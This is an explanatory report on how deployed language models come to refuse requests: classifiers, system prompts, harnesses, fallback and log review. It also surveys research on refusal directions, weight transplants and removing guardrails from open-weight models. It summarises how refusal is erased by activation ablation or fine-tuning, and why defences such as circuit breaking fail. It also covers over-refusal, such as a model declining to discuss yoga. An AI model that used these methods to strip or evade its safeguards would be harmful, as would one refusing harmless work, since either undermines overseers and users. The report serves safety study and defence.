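# How far AI safety behaviour depends on a model's weights, system prompt and wrapper code

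## What decides whether a deployed model refuses a request?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to these models and want them to decline some requests, such as for help with a cyberattack or with making a virus more dangerous. A refusal is any response in which the system declines to give that help. In a commercial product, the model is one of several components, and most of the others can also stop a request, although people usually say that "the model" refused.

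A line in a text file and a behaviour trained into the model can produce identically worded refusals. It matters which component caused the refusal, because different people control different components, and some can be changed in a minute while others require a training run.

### The parts and the people

A large model is made up of billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Pretraining first sets the weights by having the model predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training then adjusts them to teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

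The system prompt and wrapper code sit outside the weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's messages, such as "you are a support assistant for a bank; discuss only banking". Wrapper code is all the software around the model. It can include a harness, which gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. In a coding assistant, for example, the harness lets the model open files, run tests and try again after a failure. Wrapper code can also include a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that judges requests or outputs and can block them. A guardrail is any mechanism, in any of these layers, meant to stop a model from giving harmful help.

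Four parties can affect whether a deployed model refuses a request. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds a product on it, as the workplace-chat company Slack does. The host is the cloud company that runs the model on its machines, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. The user types the request. One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, both trains Claude and deploys it in its own apps.

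OpenAI and Anthropic describe much the same safeguards. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes the safeguards on the company's model Claude Fable 5, lists training, classifiers and retrospective analysis of misuse, and says that none of them is a perfect defence alone.

### One request, followed through

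Suppose a user gives an assistant a program and asks it to find a security vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. A maintainer who needs to fix the flaw and an intruder who wants to break in may type exactly the same request. Anthropic classes vulnerability-finding as ambiguous, between plainly benign requests and plainly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). The order of steps below is simplified, since some checks run while the model is still writing.

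The account comes first because it determines how strict the later steps are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets security professionals apply for looser cyber safeguards on the same models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers checking and confirming vulnerabilities, and individuals can apply for it. Writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. Ordinary code review needs no approval, and every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. On enterprise and API accounts (an API is the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), approval has no effect until the customer's administrator assigns the tier to a role or workspace.

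OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, leaves one more decision to the user. OpenAI assesses individual applicants on their subscription plan, account security, hardware security keys and proof of identity. According to OpenAI, approved users of the Codex app still get the standard refusals until they turn on a setting for the request. Neither the approval nor the setting changes the model's weights.

The input classifier checks the request next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are allowed to scan source code for vulnerabilities, but that submitting a binary, the compiled form of a program that people cannot easily read, may trigger the cyber classifier. The classifiers block a wider range of requests on the more capable Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells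 users to expect frequent blocks even on routine security work. On all these models the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so a document that the user attached but did not write can trigger one.

The developer controls this layer, which stays in place wherever the model is deployed. A sample response from AWS shows that a blocked Fable 5 request on Bedrock returns a notice citing Anthropic's usage policy. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, the real-time classifiers stay on even for customers exempt from data storage. Changing a classifier may require retraining it, but that is much less work than retraining the model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a replacement classifier in under three weeks.

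The deployer mostly controls the system prompt. Slack adds its own safety instructions to the prompt, on top of any safety training the underlying model has had, and runs content filters that a workspace administrator can set to Maximum, Default or None. A company bot whose system prompt confined it to questions about holiday leave might well have declined the user's vulnerability question for reasons unrelated to security. The developer can also add to the system prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions on the fly when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware. A refusal written by the model can therefore result from instructions that a classifier triggered.

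The model then runs and may name the flaw, decline, or do something in between, such as giving general advice on secure coding without pointing to the faulty line. A refusal at this step is ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes it from a classifier's block, which carries a machine-readable marker, and from the error returned when input fails a technical or copyright check. Only the developer can change a closed model's weights, normally by training it further, whereas anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model.

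The harness affects what a model can do in response to a request. In a plain chat window, a model can suggest that a line of code looks unsafe, but if the harness lets it run code, it can also test the line and provide proof. Deployers usually build the harness, though model developers ship their own for tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Anyone who can edit the harness's code can change it without training the model.

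Classifiers also check the answer as the model generates it. A request that looks like routine debugging can lead to a working exploit partway through the reply. The classifier then cuts the reply off, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells deployers to discard the incomplete reply.

A system can send a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. In the Claude apps, a cyber request that triggers the classifier on Opus 5 goes to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

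Deployers who use the model through the API get no fallback unless they request it. They can accept the developer's recommended route or, according to Anthropic, name up to three models from the developer's permitted list. Only a classifier's block triggers the fallback, so no second model responds when the first model itself declines. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later turns directly to the weaker model for about an hour, including turns that no classifier would have flagged.

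The harness also affects what happens after a classifier blocks a request. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn deployers that the API has no account-wide setting for falling back to a weaker model, so every call must include the setting. In a program that runs several agents at once, only the agent whose request was blocked switches to the weaker model.

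A guardrail can also act without a visible refusal. The blogger Simon Willison reported that Anthropic had planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models without telling users. After an outcry, the company replaced this with a visible fallback.

The last step, checking logs for abuse, happens after the user has the answer. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days for this purpose, and they can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic keeps at least 30 days of traffic for Fable 5 and its other most capable models, on every cloud that offers them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that this is because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. An analyst would learn much more from forty requests to find flaws, sent from linked accounts and each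 about a different hospital's software, than from any one of them alone.

Under Anthropic's new scheme, a customer can store the logs in its own cloud account and have its own staff review whatever Anthropic's automated detection flags. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI receives the type of a suspected problem but never the text. This kind of review happens too late to refuse the original request, but it can lead to a warning or a closed account, which changes the first step for later requests.

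| Layer | Who controls it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Developer sets the rules; customer's administrator assigns access; sometimes the user flips a switch | New settings |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer; deployers can add filters of their own | New settings or a retrained classifier |
| System prompt | Deployer, or the developer in its own apps | Edited text |
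| Model | Developer; anyone, if the weights are open | New weights, usually through further training |
| Harness | Deployer, or the developer in its own tools | Edited code |
| Fallback | Developer permits the targets; deployer or user turns it on or off | New settings |
| Log review | Developer runs the detection; some customers hold the logs | New rules or code |

The host mostly affects which of these controls a customer can use. For example, Bricken and colleagues noted that the API's built-in fallback did not work on Bedrock when Fable 5 launched, so deployers there had to handle the retry in their own software.

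### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that the system declines. It is of little use on its own, because a system can err either by declining harmless requests (over-refusal) or by fulfilling harmful ones (harmful compliance).

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. System A refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones, while System B refuses 60 and 50. Both refuse 55% of the 200 requests, but B complies with four times as many harmful requests as A and refuses two and a half times as many harmless ones.

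Developers choose to have some over-refusal. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The June 2026 replacement classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic knowingly accepted this, so the extra blocks are not evidence that the new classifier performs worse.

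These rates are hard to measure for two reasons. The vulnerability question is neither harmful nor harmless as it stands, so whoever builds the test has to choose a category for it, and reasonable people will choose differently. Fallback also complicates the count. If Opus 4.8 answers a question that a classifier kept from Opus 5, a tester who reads only the reply will record compliance, even though the guardrail withheld the stronger model as Anthropic intended.

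### Dependence, portability and containment

The robustness of a model's refusals can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Dependence is whether the behaviour changes when someone changes only one layer. Portability is whether someone can rebuild the behaviour on a different model, and how much work that takes. Containment is whether the guardrails keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

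Whether Slack refuses a request can depend strongly on its filter setting. The Maximum setting adds a block on profiling individual employees, and an administrator can remove that block by switching back to Default, without changing the model's weights. But the filter only applies within Slack, so a manager who is refused a ranking of their least productive staff can paste the same names into another chatbot.

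Whether a refusal behaviour can be reproduced with another model doesn't depend only on whether it comes from weights or wrapper code. Suppose a model declines to write exploits purely because of its post-training, and would still decline without its system prompt and classifiers. A second company, whose own model has had no such training, could turn away many of the same requests by putting a classifier in front of it. Some wrapper code, however, is hard to transfer. OpenAI has added classifiers that work on activations, the model's internal signals as it processes text. Such a classifier counts as wrapper code, but because it reads the internals of one particular model, a company would probably have to build it afresh for another.

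Containment can hold even when a model refuses little. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a small number of approved partners, and attackers can't use its abilities mainly because they have no account. Conversely, refusals don't guarantee containment. If a closed model refused every harmful request, and someone then published an equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed, the closed model would still score perfectly on every refusal test, but attackers could get the same abilities from the open one.

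## Where in the weights does refusal sit?

Post-training changes very many weights, and researchers have tried to find which ones matter for refusal. If refusal depended on a small, separable part of the model, anyone with the weights could change that part without affecting the model's other abilities. This would be much harder if refusal relied on the same weights as those abilities. Outside researchers can only do this work on open-weight models, so most of their evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

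### The refusal direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has an activation, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents what the model has computed there so far. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and averaged the activations for each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, at a chosen layer and token position:

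*refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests*

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0). In a real model, the researchers calculated a candidate direction at every layer for each formatting token between the user's message and the reply. They kept the candidate that most affected refusals on a separate set of requests while changing little else.

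A difference in averages might accompany refusal without causing it, so Arditi and colleagues also altered the activations as the models ran. When they added the direction, models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they erased the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and produced unsafe content. This held in 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Changing the weights themselves can have the same effect.

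The experiment shows that one direction is enough to turn refusal up or down, but later work has found others. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The differences may not matter much to someone who only wants to make a model refuse more or less.

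Researchers also calculate the direction in different ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average for prompts that the model answered from the average for prompts that it refused, regardless of whether the prompts were harmful. It measures similarity to the direction at the last token for one model and at the fifth-from-last token for another. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmful-minus-harmless formula but does not assume that it separates refusing from recognising harm.

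Huang and colleagues used the refusal direction to score how far a modified model has drifted from the official version. Across 18 modified models, the score correlated strongly with how often the models resisted harmful requests (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One exception was a Gemma variant that was less aligned with the refusal direction than the official release but complied with fewer harmful requests (8%, compared with 23%).

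### Recognising harm and declining

A well-behaved chat model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the difference between the averages in the harmful-minus-harmless formula could reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

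One study compared activations at two positions in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. At the last token of the user's message, harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, just before the reply, these requests resembled harmless requests that the model answered. The signal for harm was therefore strongest at the end of the user's message, and the signal for refusal appeared shortly afterwards.

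Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects. They gave a model a harmless question, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things.

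The harmfulness and refusal signals are only partly separate. They usually rise and fall together, and pushing Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse 94% of harmless requests, although the effect was much weaker in the other two models. But the harmfulness signal barely changed after Zhao and colleagues trained the models to accept harmful requests, so it can persist without refusal.

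Studies disagree about whether refusal directions differ between categories of harm. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal update on experiments with models of about 9 billion weights, reports two almost unrelated refusal directions for two harm categories. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly similar across categories, while harmfulness directions varied. The disagreement may arise because the informal experiments had not yet separated harmfulness from refusal, so their two directions may partly reflect different kinds of harm. The update also suggests that one of the two directions has more to do with vocabulary than with detecting harm.

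### Moving weights from one model to another

Activations show where a signal appears while a model runs, but not which weights produce it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for those weights by transplanting weights. Each layer of a model has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the model can connect "it" in one sentence with "the virus" in the sentence before. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

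Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. The models in each pair share an architecture, but one has had extra safety training. They paired RealSafe-R1-7B, whose safety training used about 15,000 examples, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and saferlhf_ultra_sft with Llama-3.1-8B. In each pair, they copied chosen weights from the model with extra safety training into the other model, replacing the matching weights, then counted how many refusals transferred.

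Three of their four benchmarks contain harmful requests. From each of these three, they kept 30 requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. The partner therefore starts at about 0 refusals out of 30, and copying all of the safety-trained model's weights into it should raise that to about 30.

| Safety-trained model | Benchmark | Refusals with attention weights moved | Refusals with MLP weights moved |
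|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

Transplanting MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting attention weights in every comparison. The smallest ratio was 27 against 10, on AdvBench. When Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the RealSafe pair with 100 harmful requests, the gap was wider, at 61 against 8. Transplanting MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The model that received them refused 33 of 100 harmless requests selected in a similar way, while the model that received attention weights refused 2.

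In both architectures, though, the MLPs hold several times as many weights as attention does, so moving them replaces much more of the model. Most of the refusal that can be moved comes with the MLPs, but this doesn't show that an individual MLP weight matters more than an attention weight. On SGXSTest, moving either part of saferlhf_ultra_sft alone recovered at most 4 of 30 refusals. The rest presumably depend on both parts together.

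Zong and colleagues also moved the MLP weights four layers at a time. They searched for the best combination by adding the most useful remaining block at each step, and layers 8 to 11 came first for both pairs on all three harmful benchmarks. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, but the concentration looks modest in their results. In the 100-request test, that block alone recovered 13 refusals and the next best recovered 11. For saferlhf_ultra_sft on SGXSTest, no single block recovered any refusals, so they broke the tie by counting other kinds of safe answer. Moving all the weights in the second half of RealSafe recovered 44 refusals out of 100, while moving those in the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, recovered 24.

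In five of the six searches, adding safety-trained blocks sometimes lowered refusal. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 requests with six blocks and 19 with all seven. On SGXSTest, the saferlhf_ultra_sft hybrid's refusals fell from 8 to 4 when the seventh of its eight blocks was added.

Some of these falls may be chance, because the models chose their words with some randomness. The fourth benchmark, OR-Bench, gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The researchers used its harmless but risky-looking requests to compare the different orders in which their searches had added blocks. The order makes no difference to the model once all seven RealSafe blocks are in place, yet that same finished model refused 3, 3 and 6 out of 30 requests in the three results. A search that always picks the highest count will also tend to pick lucky combinations. In the 100-request test,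 the final block lowered refusals only from 64 to 61. The blocks probably do interact, but it's less clear that adding safety-trained weights can make a model refuse less.

### Models that refuse before post-training

Zong and colleagues kept only requests that the partner model answered, so they measured the refusals that safety training had added, not any that were already there. Even base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, refuse some harmful requests. On a set of 100 such requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, adding the chat version's refusal direction produced more refusals, and erasing it removed nearly all of them. For these two models, post-training seems to have strengthened something that pretraining had already produced.

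One explanation is that the pretraining data contains text from chatbots. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If a user in that text asks an assistant for something harmful, a refusal is a likely continuation, especially if the model was trained on many ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant refused.

It's also doubtful that the newer models are untrained for chat. Qwen2's developers added instruction-following examples to its pretraining data and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Its predecessor, Qwen 1.5, may have had similar data. Gemma 2's developers filtered its pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. A "base model" can therefore already have some of what post-training normally provides.

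LLaMA 1 is a better test because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version's were long and moralising. Erasing the refusal direction didn't stop the base model's refusals. When the experimenters pushed it towards refusing, it often claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to help. Pythia 12B, another older base model with a publicly documented training set, refused 13%. People were writing "sorry, I can't help with that" online long before chatbots existed, though chatbot text may well explain the polished refusals of newer base models.

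### When only the wording changes

"I don't know how to do that" and "I won't help with that" can both count as refusals, but only the second concerns safety. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) found a case in which the wording of refusals changed while the model still mostly withheld harmful help. They identified 50 of the 350,208 neurons, or individual units, in Qwen3-4B's MLPs. Switching these off changed the format of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted only three replies as harmful compliance, all with disclaimers.

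In 57% of cases, the model replaced a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, then discussed the legal consequences. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control how the model phrases a refusal, and that its tendency to warn about harm comes from pretraining and is spread more widely through the network.

Many studies measure refusal by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". That method would have shown Qwen3-4B's refusals collapsing, even though the model still gave almost no harmful help. It would also count a reply as a refusal if it opened with "I'm sorry" and then gave working instructions. Arditi and colleagues added a second score, for which a separate model judged whether each reply was unsafe, so their finding that erasing the refusal direction leads to harmful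 answers doesn't depend on phrase matching.

The near-zero compliance figure is also uncertain. The researchers classed another 18% of the replies as unclear, and some of these may have contained useful help. They report that switching off the same 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on the small set of requests used to find them. They generated only 60 tokens, or two to three sentences, for each of those replies, so some that counted as compliance may have been warnings cut short. Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile without reading the replies.

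The effect also varied between models. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured opening words typical of a refusal over words such as "Sure". Switching off 50 neurons reduced this preference by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and had no effect in another Gemma model.

### Differences between model families

If refusal comes mainly from post-training, models from a developer that keeps using similar post-training should behave alike. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight chat models on four benchmarks and found that refusal varied less within model families than between them. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless requests refused on one benchmark rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models refused few harmless requests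 in every generation tested.

The statistical support for this is weak. A test for differences between families gave p-values of 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they had few generations of each family to compare. They suggest that post-training shapes refusal more than architecture or size does, but models in a family often share pretraining data too, so stability alone can't show whether post-training or pretraining data is responsible.

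Comparing Qwen-2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-7B is more informative. On OR-Bench, the Qwen model complied with 0.16% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model with 29.71%. The DeepSeek model appears to be the Qwen-based one from the transplant experiment. If so, the two have the same architecture and about the same number of weights, and a difference that large must come from training, although this comparison can't separate the effects of post-training from those of earlier stages.

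### Is refusal "a thin layer"?

Palo Alto Networks, which employs Liu and colleagues, publicised their work in a blog post, *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, that places refusal in "a thin template layer". The post reports that the format changed on 80% of requests but omits the three cases of harmful compliance in 520. It also recommends the company's own filtering product. In the paper, only the wording of refusals is a thin layer, on top of what Liu and colleagues call robust safety. The phrase fairly describes how Qwen3-4B words its refusals, but the post applies it to refusal in general.

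The work on the refusal direction is better evidence for something like a thin layer, because changing one direction was enough to make 13 models give harmful answers. But weights in many layers can contribute to that direction, so this result doesn't place refusal in one part of the network. The transplant results are consistent with this, since the best single block of MLP weights carried across only 13 refusals out of 100.

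Refusal in these models is therefore spread across many weights but easy to control from one point. The ease of control matters more for someone who can edit the weights, because the spread gives little protection if one small change can override the weights' combined effect. The harm signal that Zhao and colleagues found also doesn't stop a model from answering once its link to refusal is gone.

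## Does refusal survive when others can change the weights?

A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In May 2026 the Financial Times used freely available software to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused to discuss, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' syndicated copy of the newspaper's article. In tests with Alice, an AI safety group, altered models also responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The tests measured whether the models would answer, not whether their answers were correct.

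The software's creator told the newspaper that he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also claimed that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with his software and had downloaded them 13 million times.

These are his own figures, but they can be compared with independent counts. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Output rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after software that automates the work appeared in November 2025. 10a Labs traces a little over half of the recent originals to that software, which works out at roughly 800 by early March. The creator's figure of 3,500 may therefore include repackaged copies or models on other sites, or reflect rapid growth since then. His download figure, about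 3,700 per model, is easier to believe because *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found an average of 15,461 downloads each for 11,598 altered models on the same site.

Deleting an altered model does little once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. One account with 936 of them has disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies remain elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so acting against a few repackagers would affect more of the supply than acting against the many people who alter models.

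10a Labs found 1,643 applications built to use altered models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, since they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A language model sorted the applications and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

Google told the Financial Times that the removal of guardrails is a known problem for all open models. A person close to Meta said the company assesses what its models can do before releasing them, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Such an assessment is only useful if it assumes that someone will remove the model's refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to judge open-weight models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of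 examples).

### Why refusal goes and knowledge stays

Post-training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge. For example, a model may have learned from chemistry papers how a toxin acts on the body. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain questions about the toxin but does little to remove the facts, many of which also help it answer ordinary medical questions. Someone who undoes the refusal training therefore doesn't have to teach the model any toxicology.

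Removing refusal by changing a model's weights takes much less work than training a capable model, especially as a single direction in the activations can control refusal. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that a very small amount of further training undid the safety training of 15 open-weight models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that every safeguard added after pretraining has the same problem, because a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

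Developers have tried to make safety training harder to reverse and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations in a way that weakens its safeguards. One defence simulates tampering during safety training. The developer repeatedly tries to train the refusals away, then adjusts the model so that the same attempt would be less effective.

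Another defence, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. If this works, the model can't use what it learned about the harmful topic. Latent adversarial training adds a harder test, in which the developer disturbs the activations to provoke harmful output and trains the model to behave well anyway.

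Researchers who propose defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. A step is one update to the weights, based on a small batch of examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Part of the problem is that each team has chosen its own attacks and measure of success.

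Hossain and colleagues therefore tested 21 open-weight models, each with up to 8 billion weights, against the same nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. The researchers scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

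Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Each model's score is the worst result from many attempts, so it is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve than to what a casual one would. Without the 90% condition, some models scored as more harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous.

The defences can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose not to test the defence that simulates an attacker, partly because earlier researchers had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Circuit breaking did little harm to ordinary abilities in their tests, but it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on encyclopaedia articles with no biothreat material.

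If harmless text can bring the knowledge back, the defence can't have removed it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) gives the same warning about unlearning, which trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen topic. A model that scores low right after unlearning may still contain the knowledge but no longer show it in its answers.

### Leaving the knowledge out

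O'Brien and colleagues tried removing documents on hazardous biology from the data before pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. To filter the data, they flagged documents that contained at least two suspect terms from a keyword list. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, they used a classifier on part of the data to identify flagged documents that were harmless and keep them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

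The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. The filtered models stayed resistant through as many as 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of fine-tuning on relevant biology text, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on the encyclopaedia articles that had undone circuit breaking had no effect on them, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

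In absolute terms this isn't a large barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The stand-in texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and real weapons material could require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need, and the researchers left that question for future work.

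Filtering whole documents is also crude. An article about a flood might include one paragraph on treating cholera, so a filter must either remove the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

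Any filter makes mistakes. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of only 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not hazardous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). A filter can also miss dangerous documents, and the model may then learn from them what the developer wanted to leave out.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a small set of the network's weights for the unwanted topic. Documents labelled as on the topic could update only those weights, which the researchers deleted after training. Documents that the labelling missed also tended to update the reserved weights, so the deletion removed some of their effect too. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%.

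Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the removed documents as negative examples. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical documents, then resumed training on the filtered data. In their largest model, this barely affected how well it predicted general text, but it hurt performance on biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

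Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights, and Glarou and Jaggi removed medicine from one with about 1 billion. Both teams measured how much fine-tuning on the missing topic the model needed to predict text on that topic as well as an unfiltered model.

| Topic removed | Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Unlearning after pretraining | 13 million |
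| Biology | Document filtering | 85–92 million |
| Biology | Reserved weights, then deletion | 92 million |
| Medicine | Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Medicine | Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Medicine | Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Medicine | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Recovering the medical knowledge took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with document filtering alone. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of that model's pretraining data, and every method in the table eventually failed.

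These figures are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. One reason may be that Glarou and Jaggi's figures measure text prediction, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions. A model could pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it learns enough medicine to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi found some sign of this gap when they continued their attacks on the two largest models well past the point where text prediction had caught up. The suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone. The models in the two studies also differed greatly in size and training, and medicine is a much broader subject than hazardous biology.

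Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies. Document filtering withstood about seven times as much fine-tuning as unlearning in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, but only 1.5 times as much in Rathi and Radford's largest model. Removing knowledge before pretraining seems to last longer than suppressing it afterwards, but how much longer is unsettled. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models and stand-in subjects. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise said in its November update that filtering looked more robust but that technical safeguards for open-weight models remained immature overall.

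### Declining and not knowing

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and will if someone removes the refusal, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can't give a useful answer even if it doesn't refuse. For example, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models explained that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A test that counts only refusals would score that useless reply as compliance.

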